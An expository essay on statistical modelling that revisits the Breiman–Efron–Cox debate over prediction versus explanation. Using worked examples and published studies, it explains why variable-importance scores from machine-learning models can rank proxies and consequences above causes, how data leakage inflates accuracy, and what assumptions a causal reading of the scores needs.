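Efron had expressed similar doubts in 2001, in a published reply to an essay by Breiman from the same year. The essay divided statisticians into two cultures: those who assume a formula for how nature produces the data, estimate its coefficients and interpret them, and those who treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought that many of their conclusions described the formula instead of nature. He argued that the usual tests of fit rarely reveal a bad formula, while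 accuracy on new cases does. He therefore thought it sounder to find the most accurate model, however complicated, and then extract information from it with tools such as importance scores.

His main example was the hepatitis data, in which 32 of 155 patients died. Predicting survival for everyone is wrong 20.6% of the time. A logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. Variables 7 and 11 stood out in the regression when its coefficients were divided by their standard errors. But a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Variables 12 and 17 stood out in the forest's permutation importance scores. A forest with either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better.

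Breiman thought this explained an earlier result from Diaconis and Efron, who had repeated another analyst's selection of variables on 500 resamples of the patients. None of the four original variables appeared in more than 60% of the resamples, so they concluded that nobody should take the selection too seriously. Breiman replied that variables 12 and 17 are substitutes, so selecting one often keeps the other out. One or the other appeared in seven of the ten resamples that Diaconis and Efron had listed. Efron answered that the figure over all the resamples was 60%, barely more than the 59% for variable 19 alone. He asked in what sense any of the three was important.

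Breiman also fitted a forest to data on 345 liver patients. It ranked three blood tests highest and helped divide the severe cases into two groups, one with high results on those tests and one with low results. In lymphoma data on 81 patients and 4,682 genes, another forest gave every gene a score, which Breiman thought would be difficult to do accurately with a conventional model.

The hepatitis example is good evidence that the regression ranked the variables badly. But Breiman checked the forest's ranking by testing prediction again, so the check confirms only that variables 12 and 17 are useful for predicting. In the public data file, variable 12 records ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and variable 17 records the level of albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Ascites and low albumin are mainly signs that the liver is already failing.

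David Cox, the other leading critic, objected that the most interesting predictions often concern conditions unlike those in the data. He asked, for example, how much cancer the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. A model trained on current practice can't predict that without some account of how X-rays cause cancer. Cox wanted statistical descriptions that were at least potentially causal, though he thought that one type of study could rarely establish a cause. Efron wrote that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient". It is enough for reading handwritten addresses at a post office, but the hepatitis study was also meant to improve the medical understanding of the disease.

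Breiman agreed with Cox that a model combining scientific knowledge with the available data is reasonable for questions like the one about X-rays. He replied to Efron that the more accurate a model is, the more one can trust the variables it "fingers as important". In 2020 Efron conceded that Breiman had been more prescient about the rise of prediction algorithms, but he kept his doubts about their use in science. *The Two Cultures*, a retrospective written twenty years after the essay, also calls Breiman's observations timely but objects that he made explanation secondary to prediction.

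Breiman's rule about accuracy is partly right. We can learn little about a subject from a model that predicts badly, but a model can also predict well by using a predictor that has no influence on the outcome.

### Symptoms, intermediate steps and proxies

Suppose that salt raises blood pressure, high blood pressure damages the kidneys, and damaged kidneys leak protein into the urine. In suitable units, with every noise term independent and normally distributed,

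salt = a normal variable with average 0 and variance 1

pressure = salt + noise of variance 1

damage = pressure + noise of variance 1

protein = damage + noise of variance 0.25

An analyst wants to predict damage from the other three variables. The difference between pressure and damage has a variance of 1, and the difference between protein and damage has a variance of 0.25, so protein is four times as precise and gets four times the weight. The best prediction is 0.2 × pressure + 0.8 × protein, with a mean squared error of 0.2. Salt has a coefficient of zero because it adds no information about damage once pressure is known. The formulas for linear models give the scores below, and the last row follows from the equations.

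| | Salt | Pressure | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0 | 0.16 | 4.16 |
| Drop-and-refit importance | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| Change in damage if someone raises it by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three scores rank protein first, although removing protein from the urine would not help the kidneys. Two of them are zero for salt, although eating less of it would help as much as lowering blood pressure by the same amount. Each score still correctly measures something about prediction. A clinic that only wants to detect kidney damage could measure protein alone, with a squared error of 0.23, and save the cost of the other two measurements.

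Including protein as a predictor lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.2 but makes the ranking a worse guide to treatment. Without protein, the top-ranked predictor is pressure, with a permutation importance of 4, and lowering pressure would protect the kidneys. Salt still scores 0, and it gets a positive score, 2, only when the analyst leaves out pressure as well. The score of a cause can therefore depend entirely on which of its consequences are included as predictors.

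Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, observed the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 rows and eight predictors. One predictor was a consequence of the outcome, calculated as half its value plus a little noise. In a random forest it received nearly all the importance, by both split gain and SHAP. Another predictor influenced the outcome through a measured intermediate and had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome, but scored close to zero. Removing the first predictor didn't solve the problem, because the forest then relied more on the intermediate and a more remote cause. Vowels concludes that importance scores are not a reliable way even to find which variables are correlated with an outcome. Researchers can instead measure each variable's association with the outcome separately.

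A proxy can also displace a cause because it is easier to measure. Suppose lung damage depends on how much a person has smoked, and that amount has variance 1. A questionnaire records the smoking with an error of variance 1, while an instrument reads the stains on the person's fingers, which track the smoking with an error of variance only 0.1. The best model gives the stains ten times the weight of the questionnaire. The permutation importance is 1.53 for the stains and 0.03 for the questionnaire, even though removing the stains would not reduce lung damage.

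Dates are often proxies for something else. *Predicting retracted research* (2025) describes models that predict which scientific papers journals will later retract. Leaving out the year of publication lowered the models' average accuracy most, to 64.1%, but leaving out the topic lowered it almost as much, to 64.4%. The researchers think the models learned how retractions had changed over time, and sensibly did not conclude that some years produce riskier research.

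*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists misreadings of attribution scores in published applied papers. Some papers treat a predictor's share of a prediction as the amount the prediction would change if the predictor rose by one unit. Others take a higher score to mean that a predictor matters more in the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports either reading without strong extra assumptions.

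### What the scores are good for in science

Defenders can accept all of this and still use importance scores to decide what to investigate. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues that predictors with large direct effects on a fitted function can at least suggest follow-up studies.

*Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* describes a search for genetic variants that act in combination to influence the mass of the heart's left ventricle. Two conventional genetic studies first cut 15 million variants to 1,405. The researchers then trained a type of random forest to distinguish people with high ventricular mass from people with low mass, and looked for variants that repeatedly occurred together along the paths of its trees. This pointed to interactions among a few genes. To test these interactions, the researchers silenced genes in heart muscle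 cells grown from human stem cells, and found that the effects on cell size did not simply add up. The forest made the list of candidates short enough to test. The evidence for the causal claim comes from the experiment, which doesn't show how many interactions the forest missed.

Scores can also expose a leak, which is information in the predictors that would not be available when someone uses the model. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review, found that many models of kidney disease used laboratory values that help define the disease. Such a model can be very accurate without predicting the disease early. If a ranking puts one of these values far ahead of the rest, a doctor reading the ranking can spot the problem at once.

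The review also warns about leaks that don't show up in a ranking, such as having records of the same patient in both the training and test data, or choosing predictors before splitting the data. Choosing predictors too early may have undermined a published claim by Heng and colleagues that gene activity in a mother's blood could predict premature birth. *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth* (2025) reassessed their model and suggests that a leak had inflated its performance. Researchers in this field often use all the patients to select the genes that differ most between the outcome groups, and only then set some patients aside for testing. The reassessment's own validation study had contained the same mistake until a reviewer noticed it.

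In a rough example, an analyst measures 5,000 independent genes, none related to the outcome, in 50 cases and 50 controls, and keeps the ten that differ most between the groups. By chance alone, those ten will differ by about 3.4 standard errors, which here is 0.67 standard deviations. Because the analyst chose them using all the patients, the differences also appear in the test patients. The sum of the ten genes separates the groups by 0.67 × √10, or about 2.1 standard deviations. A rule based on that sum will seem about 85% accurate, but it would be right only half the time on new patients. The genes would have high importance scores on the test set despite being useless. To avoid this, the analyst has to repeat the selection for each new split, using only the training patients.

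Analysts can also use importance scores to decide what to measure or change. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, proposes the share of explained variance as a measure of practical significance, to use alongside p-values or instead of them, and discusses using it to choose variables for intervention. This is a reasonable guide to what to measure, but it works for interventions only if the analyst has already excluded predictors that the outcome causes. In the kidney example, protein has 58% of the explained variance but is the one variable not worth treating. Coleman combines the scores with correlations and the analyst's judgement to work out part of the causal structure, but the result depends heavily on that judgement.

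### What a causal reading needs

The simplest way to learn whether a predictor affects the outcome is to set its value at random. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the predictor is then unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect, provided two other conditions hold. Consistency means that a person who has a certain value gets the same outcome as if someone had assigned it. Positivity means that every value of interest occurs in the data. If an experiment on salt met these conditions, researchers could find its effect on the kidneys by comparing groups, without any importance score.

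Where nobody can run an experiment, a score can still have a causal meaning, but it needs more assumptions. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, derive the permutation importance of a treatment for the true average response, the function that gives the average outcome for each combination of predictors. If half the patients receive a treatment, independently of their other characteristics, the result is

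permutation importance = ½ × average over patients of (effect of the treatment on patients of that kind)²

As in the reversing drug model, effects in opposite directions don't cancel, but the score can't tell benefit from harm.

This reading depends on four things:

- The fitted model is close to the true average response, including for the shuffled rows.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. Copies violate this, since one copy fixes the value of the other.
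- The other predictors include all the common causes of the treatment and the outcome.
- The other predictors do not include consequences of the treatment or the outcome.

The last condition follows from the third as Khan and colleagues state it, but it is easy to overlook because adding predictors usually improves accuracy. In the kidney example, it excludes both pressure and protein when the question is about salt. Salt's permutation importance is then 2, the correct average of the squared effects. To check this condition, an analyst needs to know what came first and what causes what, which can't be learned from accuracy or the scores. Researchers often write this knowledge down as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

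Some algorithms try to infer from data which variables cause which. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) applied two of them to health records, to separate predictors that cause heart failure from those that heart failure causes, and compared the resulting causal strengths with ordinary importance scores. This is the right question to study, but the algorithms rely on the same observational records and on assumptions about them, so a surprising result is still only a hypothesis to test by experiment.

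Researchers who use experimental data also have to choose what to compare a model with and which effects to look for. Raskutti and colleagues discuss models trained on studies in which biologists switch off one gene at a time and record how the cell's other genes respond. The disturbance itself changes a cell, whichever gene it targets. A model that learns only this shared response can therefore look successful, unless researchers compare it with a baseline that predicts the same response every time. Switching off one gene may also affect another only through a third. Raskutti and colleagues suggest that a search for drug targets should arguably concentrate on direct effects. That isn't always the better choice. In the example, salt has no direct effect on the kidneys, but eating less of it would still protect them.
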